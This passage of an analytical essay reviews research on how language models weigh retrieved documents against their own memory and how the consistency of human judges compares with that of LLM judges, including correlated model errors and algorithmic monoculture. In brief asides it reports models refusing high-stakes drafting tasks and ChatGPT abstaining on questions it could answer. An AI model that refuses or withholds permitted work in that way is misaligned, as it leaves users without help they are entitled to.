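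*Three Regimes* also overstates the disagreement it sets out to explain. It reports a gap of 49 points by subtracting the 47% of cases in which Longpre's models supposedly kept to memory from the 96% in which Xie's followed the document, which is the opposite outcome. If both figures measured how often models kept to memory, they would be 47% and 4%, a gap of 43 points. Moreover, no single percentage can represent results that ranged from 1.5% to over 50%. Another of its four contradictions is between Xie's paper and a second work, but the reference for the second work leads to Xie's paper, which reported both findings.

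### When the instructions name the source

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They identified questions that a model answered consistently across several phrasings. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an absurd passage that contradicted it. If a model answered that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the absurd passage might attribute them to a dance party.

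Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. It did much more harm when the model had to use only the passage or only its own knowledge. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it and 71.8% with an absurd one.

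The study counted GPT-5.2's own earlier answer as correct, so the fall to 33.7% doesn't mean that false documents made the model wrong two thirds of the time. The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and GPT-5.2 may sometimes have switched to an answer that was just as good. Even so, it failed to follow the instruction to ignore the passage.

GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test of the same ability, following the document only 6% of the time. This may be because the model is newer, because his instructions warned that the document might contain errors, or because his documents were single sentences, often naming the wrong film director. Sun's team found that stronger instructions changed the scores but not how the three kinds of passage ranked. A company that needs its model to ignore documents should therefore test it on plausible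 ones.

An LLM judge can have the same problem. In one of Sun's examples, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and GPT-4o had to check whether a reply matched the reference answer, "yes". The reply said yes but, like the passage it was based on, recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Its task was to compare answers, so its own knowledge distorted the score, even though few people would want such advice to pass. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

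### When documents disagree with each other

Yang's team built a test of 5,781 conflicts between documents. On the three types with a single correct answer, these were the accuracies of three leading models from 2025:

| Model | Faulty reasoning | Misinformation | Outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |

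Even the best model got about a third of the questions about outdated information wrong, although the researchers had attached explicit dates to many of the statements.

The order of the documents affects the answer, as it does with LLM judges, but not always in the same direction. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary. Xie's team found that PaLM2, an older Google model, favoured whichever passage came last. It kept to its remembered answer in 39% of cases when the passage supporting that answer came first and in 72% when that passage came second. *MillStone* reports that in tests with ConflictBank the larger models favoured later evidence. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by always putting the best source first, but can ask the question with the documents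 in several orders and see whether the answer changes.

The number of documents matters as well. ChatGPT kept the answer it had given from memory in 30% of cases when one passage supported it and two contradicted it, and in 86% when two supported it and one contradicted it. Following the majority is sensible if the sources are independent, but ChatGPT itself had written many of these passages. Sun's team got a similar effect just by repeating one passage. The remaining errors then tended to favour the answer that appeared more often, as if six copies of a passage were six separate sources.

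Xie's team also reports a strong confirmation bias, in which models prefer documents that agree with their memory. The evidence for this is mixed. Given one passage that supports its memory and one that contradicts it, an unbiased model would keep to its memory about half the time. GPT-4 did so in 65% of cases, ChatGPT in only 43%, and most of the others in between 50% and 60%. Preferring memory is reasonable if the memory is good, but GPT-4 had answered only 51% of the PopQA questions correctly without documents.

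### Inside the model

Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, happens in many parallel units called attention heads. Jeripity Venkata reports a 2024 finding by Jin and colleagues that some heads mainly retrieve facts from memory while others mainly copy information from the context. Both kinds contribute to the scores of the possible next tokens.

As a simplified example, suppose that memory heads add 3 to the score for "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland, and context heads add 4 to the score for "London" because the prompt says so. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "London" 73% of the time. If a different prompt reduces the context heads' contribution from 4 to 2, the model answers "London" only 27% of the time. This may be why small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Fouilhé's team found that rewording the question could change a model's reliance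 on memory by 80 percentage points or more.

When the documents are more trustworthy than the model's memory, an engineer can try switching off the memory heads. Jin's team had some success with this kind of intervention, but it relies on each head having a fixed role. Later work by Li and colleagues, which Fouilhé's paper summarises, found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. It also found that the effect of changing several heads together wasn't the sum of their separate effects. An adjustment that works on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

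Researchers know a little more about where the choice happens. Fouilhé's team converted the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied contradictions within memory and located them in the last few layers of all four models it tested. There, too, changing selected heads worked better than changing whole layers.

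Failing to detect the conflict may not be the main problem. Yang's team reports that the internal states of two open models differ measurably depending on whether the documents conflict. Researchers can read this information from the internal states, but the models may not use it when they write an answer.

### Memory that disagrees with itself

A model whose training data contained several answers to a question may give different answers on different runs. Semantic entropy measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. The researcher samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

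$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten answers all mean "Paris", $H$ is 0, however differently they are worded. If nine say one thing and one says another, $H$ is 0.47, and an even split between two answers gives 1.

Semantic entropy measures occasion noise, so, like any noise audit, it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that answers "Argentina" on every run has a semantic entropy of zero, whether or not Argentina are still champions.

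*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that never change with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. As expected, models showed more internal conflict about changing and disputed facts. Contradictory documents shifted the models' answers less for these facts than for fixed ones, although an uncertain model might be expected to accept a document more readily. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on her group's research, Augenstein (2025) points out that the facts that most often need correcting are therefore the hardest to correct with a retrieved document.

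Documents tend to shift a model's answer less when the fact is more changeable, perhaps because a model that has read several answers to a question treats the document's answer as just one more. Jeripity Venkata gives a modest correlation of −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variance. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement within a model's memory, had practically no correlation with how far a document shifts the answer, so it doesn't predict whether the model will accept a correction. In Jeripity Venkata's own test, how often people had edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, made no difference to how firmly models kept to memory. But most of his questions were about fixed facts such as a film's director, where an edit rarely means that the answer has changed.

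### Why no fixed rule works

The simplest policies are to always trust the context or to always trust memory. Longpre's team showed that training can bring a model close to always trusting the context. After they added altered passages to T5's training data, its memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and it answered unfamiliar questions more accurately. But a model trained this way will also repeat whatever is in a mistaken or malicious document.

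A document's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when it contradicts the model's memory. Suppose documents are right 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 99% of the time on facts that never change, and each question has only two plausible answers. In 1,000 questions about such facts, the document is right and memory wrong about 10 times (0.95 × 0.01), while memory is right and the document wrong about 50 times (0.05 × 0.99). The documents are therefore wrong in about five out of six conflicts.

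When facts have a 20% chance of changing each year, a model's memory of them is right only 64% of the time after two years. In 1,000 questions about such facts, the document is right and memory is wrong 342 times, and the reverse happens 32 times. Over all 2,000 questions, including those about fixed facts, always trusting the document gives the wrong answer in about 80 conflicts, and always trusting memory does so in about 350. Trusting memory for fixed facts and documents for changing ones reduces the number of wrong answers in conflicts to about 40.

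Even that rule fails when the user wants something else. Someone who asks for a summary of a novel set in an independent Texas doesn't want the model to correct the history, but someone who asks whether an article is accurate wants the model to check the article's claims.

### Labels, disclosure and abstaining

Source labels can provide the information the probability calculation needs, namely who published a document, when, and whether it copied another. An operator can also remove duplicates before the model sees them. But a label helps only if the model uses it, and Yang's results show that models can go wrong even when statements are dated. Augenstein's group studied real retrieved documents and found that references to external sources had little correlation with how much a model relied on a document. Dishonest publishers can also supply false labels.

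The model can instead report the disagreement and leave the decision to the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading models do this without being asked. They chose questions on health, economics and psychology that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then added a document that argued for a wrong answer. The models had to give a short justification and a choice. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict.

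Most often, a model adopted the document's answer without comment. Sometimes it pointed out the conflict but still adopted the wrong answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so a user who can't see the reasoning would miss the warning. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to give the right answer, but that doesn't prove that telling them to mention conflicts would make them more accurate. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings, which suggests that users can't depend on models to flag the most misleading documents.

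In a second test, the models had to use such documents for realistic tasks like drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the high-stakes tasks more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the false claim. A correction is usually more helpful if the model is right. A language model scored all these replies, so the scores may have the bias that Sun's team found in such judges.

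Some researchers have built separate conflict detectors. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Seeing through the Conflict*. It estimates whether a document is relevant, whether it is factually consistent and whether the model could answer without it, then feeds these estimates to the model. They report that in their own tests on small models, misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting. They also calculate that if 30% of retrievals are bad and the detector misses a fifth of those, the misses alone can raise the error rate by up to 6 percentage points. When Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for handling documents, none was clearly the best.

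Abstaining requires a model to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Longpre's team compared T5's confidence with and without a replaced name in the passage. T5 was less confident with the replaced name in 74% of cases for questions from the training data and 64% for questions with unfamiliar answers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A confidence threshold would therefore catch some conflicts and miss many others. Models also differ in how often they abstain. When Xie's team gave models a single irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, while Llama2-7B did so 1.4% of the time and usually gave an irrelevant answer. ChatGPT had already answered all of these questions from memory, so by abstaining it withheld answers it could have given.

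Most of these experiments use conflicts that researchers created on purpose. Augenstein reports that real retrieved documents contradict a model's memory much less often, and that models ignore real documents less than the artificial tests suggest. A warning on every answer would therefore usually be a false alarm, and users would soon stop reading it.

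## People and models compared on the same cases

Most studies of noise test either people or models. A few give both the same cases, but they often measure different kinds of noise in each, so those results don't directly show which is more consistent.

The disagreement among the 232 candidates who sentenced one offender in the Polish exam combines level, pattern and occasion noise, but one model sentencing that offender 232 times shows only occasion noise, because it is a single judge. In the courtroom example, the total noise variance was 24, of which occasion noise made up 4. A model whose answers had a variance of 6 would look four times as consistent as the judges together, even though either judge would vary less than the model when hearing the same case again.

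A fair test compares repeated runs of a model with repeated answers from one person, or a panel of models with a panel of people. Comparing one model with several people is still useful, because a court that replaced both judges with this model would cut its noise variance from 24 to 6. But that reduction comes from having one judge instead of two, and giving every case to Judge A would reduce the variance even more.

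### Sentencing

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in *Justice Quarterly*, compared 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models received each case with several kinds of prompt, some containing only the question, some adding examples, and some telling the model to reason step by step. The sentences the models gave varied significantly less than the judges'.

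The judges' spread includes all three kinds of noise. The models' spread includes occasion noise, the effect of the prompts, and any differences between the three models. With only three models compared against 123 people, the result is better evidence about replacing many judges with one model than about whether a model is more consistent than a person.

The study also concludes that models can be more accurate than judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence for an invented crime, so the researchers used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. All the models were closer to that average than the judges were.

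This benchmark favours any model that stays near the middle. The judges' mean squared distance from their own average is their noise variance, wherever the right sentence lies, so a model beats them if it stays within one standard deviation of that average. In case 1 of the courtroom example, the right sentence was 15 months, the judges averaged 18, and their noise variance was 40:

| | Squared error against the judges' average | Squared error against the right sentence |
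|---|---|---|
| The two judges | 40 | 49 |
| Model that always gives 15 months | 9 | 0 |
| Model that always gives 18 months | 0 | 9 |
| Model that always gives 24 months | 36 | 81 |

Scoring against the judges' average makes the model that gives 24 months look better than the judges, although it is much worse. It also makes the model that is always right look worse than the one that copies the judges' bias.

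The researchers call their benchmark conservative and argue that a model that beats the judges on it is closer to any plausible right answer. This is true if the model's average matches the judges', because it then has the same bias and less noise, but not if the model is consistently harsher or more lenient than they are, unless the judges err in the other direction.

A pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases instead. The models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had actually imposed and were about as severe. They were also consistent across runs of one model and between models. The study covers inconsistency in models more fully, because it includes differences between models as well as occasion noise. But a real case normally has only one sentence, so the study can't measure how much other human judges would have differed from it.

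Models don't always agree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Because each of these models gave almost the same advice every time, repeated tests of either one alone would have shown almost no noise, even though a company consulting GPT-5 and another consulting Claude Opus 4.1 would nearly always have received opposite advice.

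Sentencing may be easier to agree on than breach of contract. Courts publish many sentencing decisions that models can learn from, while lawyers and economists still argue about whether it is wrong to break a contract and pay damages.

### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision had followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the earlier experiment, and none of the prompt changes tested made it decide more like the judges.

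This mainly shows which facts influence a decision, although people often take it as evidence about consistency. If every judge were equally lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, there would be no noise, though there might be bias, depending on whether sympathy should count. The 31 judges were also split across four versions of the case, leaving only about eight for each version, too few to measure their disagreement well.

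A later experiment by Posner and his collaborators is more directly relevant to noise. Participants had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, some by applying a firm rule and others a flexible standard. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, while the AI models applied the law with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

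This question had an accepted legal answer, so the experiment could test accuracy as well as consistency, and the models did better on both. But the experiment covered only one narrow, technical question, of a kind that judges often leave to their clerks. The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows.

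Posner considers the models' consistency a possible weakness. In the lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In an earlier blog post, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), he and Saran argue that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them.

His argument is a good defence of considering more facts, but a weaker defence of noise. Two judges who both show mercy to a sympathetic defendant are using discretion and still agree, but if only one of them shows mercy, the sentence depends on who hears the case. In the lecture, Posner also defended human judgment for the closest cases, where he wants a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it." This argument is about accountability and holds even if the human is less consistent.

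### Twenty scripts from one model

The strongest evidence against the models comes from a statistics competition. In 2016, the American Causal Inference Conference asked teams of statisticians to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The treatment wasn't assigned at random, so people who received it differed from those who didn't, and simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. The organisers had generated the treatments and outcomes by computer, so they knew the true effects. The teams didn't see the data. They worked from written instructions, and each team submitted one program that had to analyse every dataset.

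In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions 20 times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model for programming. Three of its scripts failed to run. They measured the errors of the other 17 in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion, and three others had errors of about 3, 1,160 and 2,573.

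The experts' entries differed much less than the model's 20 scripts. The standard deviation of the error scores was 0.029 for the experts and 58 billion for the model, or 709 without its two worst scripts. The model varied far more even though the comparison was uneven in its favour. The experts' entries came from different teams and so contained every kind of noise, while the scripts contained only one model's occasion noise.

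The standard deviation is in the billions because two scripts had enormous errors, so it doesn't describe the typical script. Eight scripts used an existing software package for causal forests, and their errors were comparable to those of middling entries in the competition. Most of the others tried to program a different method from scratch and got it wrong. Whether the user received a usable estimate therefore depended largely on which method the model happened to choose. Even the eight better scripts were less accurate than the best experts, and their margins of error excluded the true effect too often.

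The experts also had some advantages. Statisticians who found the task too difficult could choose not to enter, whereas every script from the model counted. The organisers made nine of the 18 expert entries after the competition by combining features of the best methods. The teams also presumably tested their code before submitting it. A model that tested its script on invented data would have detected a crash, and probably also an implausible result such as an effect of 100 billion standard deviations.

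Perrett and colleagues anticipate the objection that a better prompt would have helped. They reply that writing one would take expertise, so the credit would belong to the person who wrote it. That is fair if the prompt recommends a statistical method, but telling a model to test its program takes little expertise. The study is good evidence against using this model's scripts unchecked. It tested only one model, so it is weaker evidence about other models or about agents that test and correct their own work.

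### People and LLM judges on one scale

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured people and models with the same test, SAGE. A judge compares two answers to a question, then compares them again in the opposite order. The inconsistency score is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts don't match. Picking winners by coin toss would give a score of 0.5.

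In the easy version, the answers to each question come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from the same model, so they are closer in quality. Thirteen models judged answers to 650 questions, and 20 graduate students judged answers to a sample of 50. These are some of the scores:

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
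| People | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 |

Seven of the 13 models were more consistent than the people on the easy pairs, but only three were on the hard pairs, one of them by just 0.001. Llama did worse than random choice would, which can happen if a judge often picks whichever answer comes first.

The human inconsistency score is also higher than it would be for a single person. To stop people from relying on memory, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so a mismatch could mean either that the order affected someone or that two students had different opinions. Each model was compared only with itself, which is an easier test, yet most models still did worse than people on the hard pairs. Because Gemini also had the easier test, its better score doesn't prove that it is more consistent than an individual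 student would be.

SAGE also checks whether a judge's verdicts fit together. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can match those preferences. The researchers counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change before a ranking fitted them all. On the hard version, the average was 6.5 for the people and ranged from 4.1 to 8.9 for the models. This comparison has the same flaw, because combining verdicts from several students whose rankings are coherent but different can produce an incoherent set.

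### What makes people and models vary

Tiredness, mood and even a number that has nothing to do with the case can influence a human judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) mentions experiments in which the number rolled on rigged dice changed the sentences people gave. Models don't get tired, but their answers depend on random sampling, the wording of the request and sometimes how busy the server is.

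People and models may share some biases. The same paper tested language models for biases known in people, including the halo effect, in which one attractive quality makes everything else about a person seem better. It reports that the models did modestly better than human benchmarks, but concludes that variation between models and between outputs still limits the models' use in court.

Fixed settings, a single template and repeated questions can reduce a model's variation, but they have no real equivalent for people. A court can't stop a judge's mood from affecting decisions, and a judge who hears the same case 50 times will remember it from earlier hearings.

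The causes also differ in how many cases they affect at once. When a judge has a bad afternoon, the people in that courtroom are affected, but judges elsewhere are unlikely to have one at the same time. A badly worded template affects every case in every office that uses it.

### Why averaging doesn't remove shared errors

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that models can score answers consistently but inaccurately. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average ratings of nine people, and Qwen's had a correlation of only 0.340. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

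The nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' poor results. Such close agreement is unusual. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 63% and 66% between human raters in two well-known datasets, though those percentages count matching choices and aren't directly comparable with a correlation. The answers in Tiwari's test came from a very weak model, which may have made good and bad ones easy for people to tell apart.

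If one judge is unreliable, an organisation might average the answers of several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose that, over many cases, each of $n$ judges has errors with variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The sum of their errors has $n$ variance terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms of $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

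$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With $s^2 = 100$ and ten judges, the variance of their average is 10 if $r = 0$ but 64 if $r = 0.6$. In the second case, each judge's error can be split into a shared part with a variance of 60 and a private part with a variance of 40. Averaging cuts the private variance to 4 but leaves the shared variance at 60. Even with a million judges, the total would be about 60, which is more than the variance of 50 for two judges with unrelated errors.

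For this reason, a panel of people may be more accurate than a panel of models even if each person is less accurate than each model. As a made-up example, suppose people's errors have a variance of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, while models' errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.6. The error variance is then 38 for the average of ten people and 64 for the average of ten models. People who attended the same law school or read the same guidelines can share errors too, so finding out whether the human panel has an advantage requires measuring $r$ for both.

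A panel of different models should do better than repeated runs of one model, because those runs all share the model's bias. In Feng's test, however, combining three strong models only lowered the inconsistency score on the hard pairs to 0.245, from 0.250 for the best of the three alone.

### Different models, the same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether AI judges of different designs make different mistakes. LLM judges can reason in words before they answer, while decision models, which are cheaper, only return a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds judged 5,003 items that people had also judged, for example deciding whether a chemistry answer met a particular requirement.

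The researchers looked at the errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the companies behind the LLM judges also repeated the errors.

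A sensible way to save money is to let a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a better one. This did cut costs, but even with the best possible settings it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the LLM judges mostly failed on the same cases as Jev.

The 96% applies only to Jev's most confident errors, so the overlap across all its errors may be smaller. Some of these "errors" may also be mistakes in the human labels. If a label is wrong, good judges should all disagree with it in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that part of the pattern may instead come from human raters following conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, such as overlooking small faults.

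They also cite two 2025 studies that suggest the problem is wider. Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors across more than 350 models, particularly among the larger and more accurate ones, even when different companies had made them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. If so, replacing each member of a panel with a better model would reduce $s^2$ but raise $r$.

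In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of maths lessons from American primary schools on several aspects of teaching. They could compare the models' ratings with trained experts' ratings of the same lessons, and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year relative to what their earlier results would suggest.

The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with the experts' ratings. That alone doesn't show that the models were wrong, since expert ratings are noisy too. If two experts' ratings of the same lessons have a correlation of 0.36, even a model whose ratings matched the true quality of every lesson would have a correlation of only 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with either expert. The experts had also watched videos, while the models were all given the same transcripts, so the models all lacked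 the information that was only in the videos.

Neither point explains the results on learning. In many cases, the lessons that models rated higher came from teachers whose pupils had learned less. Noise in the measurements pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't by itself turn a positive relationship into a negative one. Combining models often made the mismatch between ratings and learning worse, even when the researchers counted only the lessons on which three models agreed. A school that treated agreement between models as confirmation would have become more confident in a misleading rating. However, the estimates of learning are rough, and part of one lesson is a small sample of a year's teaching.

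Hardy and Kim also split up the variance of the models' squared errors in predicting learning. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. Larger shares came from how particular models responded to particular transcripts, which is closer to pattern noise than to level noise. Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. That is less certain for prompts than it seems from the 15% figure, because their best estimate of the prompt's own share is 2% but the plausible range extends to 58%. The calculation leaves out the experts' errors, so it can't be used to tell whether people or models were noisier.

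### One model in many institutions

Shared errors matter more when many institutions use the same model, a situation that researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose that 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten banks, and that every bank wrongly refuses 10% of them. The banks make 100,000 wrong refusals in total, however those refusals are spread among the applicants:

| | Banks make independent errors | Banks all use one model |
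|---|---|---|
| Accepted by every bank | about 35,000 | 90,000 |
| Refused by some banks but not others | about 65,000 | 0 |
| Refused by every bank | practically none | 10,000 |

Every bank is equally accurate in both columns. Most people get at least one wrong refusal when the banks' errors are independent, but they can go to another bank. If the banks all use one model, 10,000 people can't get a loan anywhere.

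The argument reverses when somebody needs everyone's approval. Suppose a company must get permits from ten agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 10% of sound applications. If the agencies err independently, only 35% of companies with sound applications will get all ten permits. If the agencies all use the same model, 90% will. A shared error is also easier to find, as the comparison with thousands of Wal-Mart managers suggested, and correcting the model removes the error everywhere the model is used.

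Buying models from different companies may help only partly. If each of the ten banks had its own model, but half of each model's wrong refusals fell on the same 5,000 people, those people still couldn't get a loan from any of the banks. A change in a shared model can also affect all its users at once. If all ten banks use the same model and the provider changes it but keeps its name, all ten may start refusing the same people in the same week.

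A defendant usually faces one judge, but an appeal gives some protection if that judge is wrong. If an appeal judge errs in 10% of cases, independently of the trial judge, the appeal will correct 90% of wrong decisions. If both judges rely on the same model, the appeal may correct none. In surveys cited in the University of Chicago Law School report, most federal judges said they use AI tools in some way. If many of them consult the same few models, their mistakes could become more alike, even if they still make the decisions themselves.

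Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so institutions could deliberately choose different ones. Applicants as a group would benefit, but a bank has little reason to make the effort because its own accuracy would stay the same.
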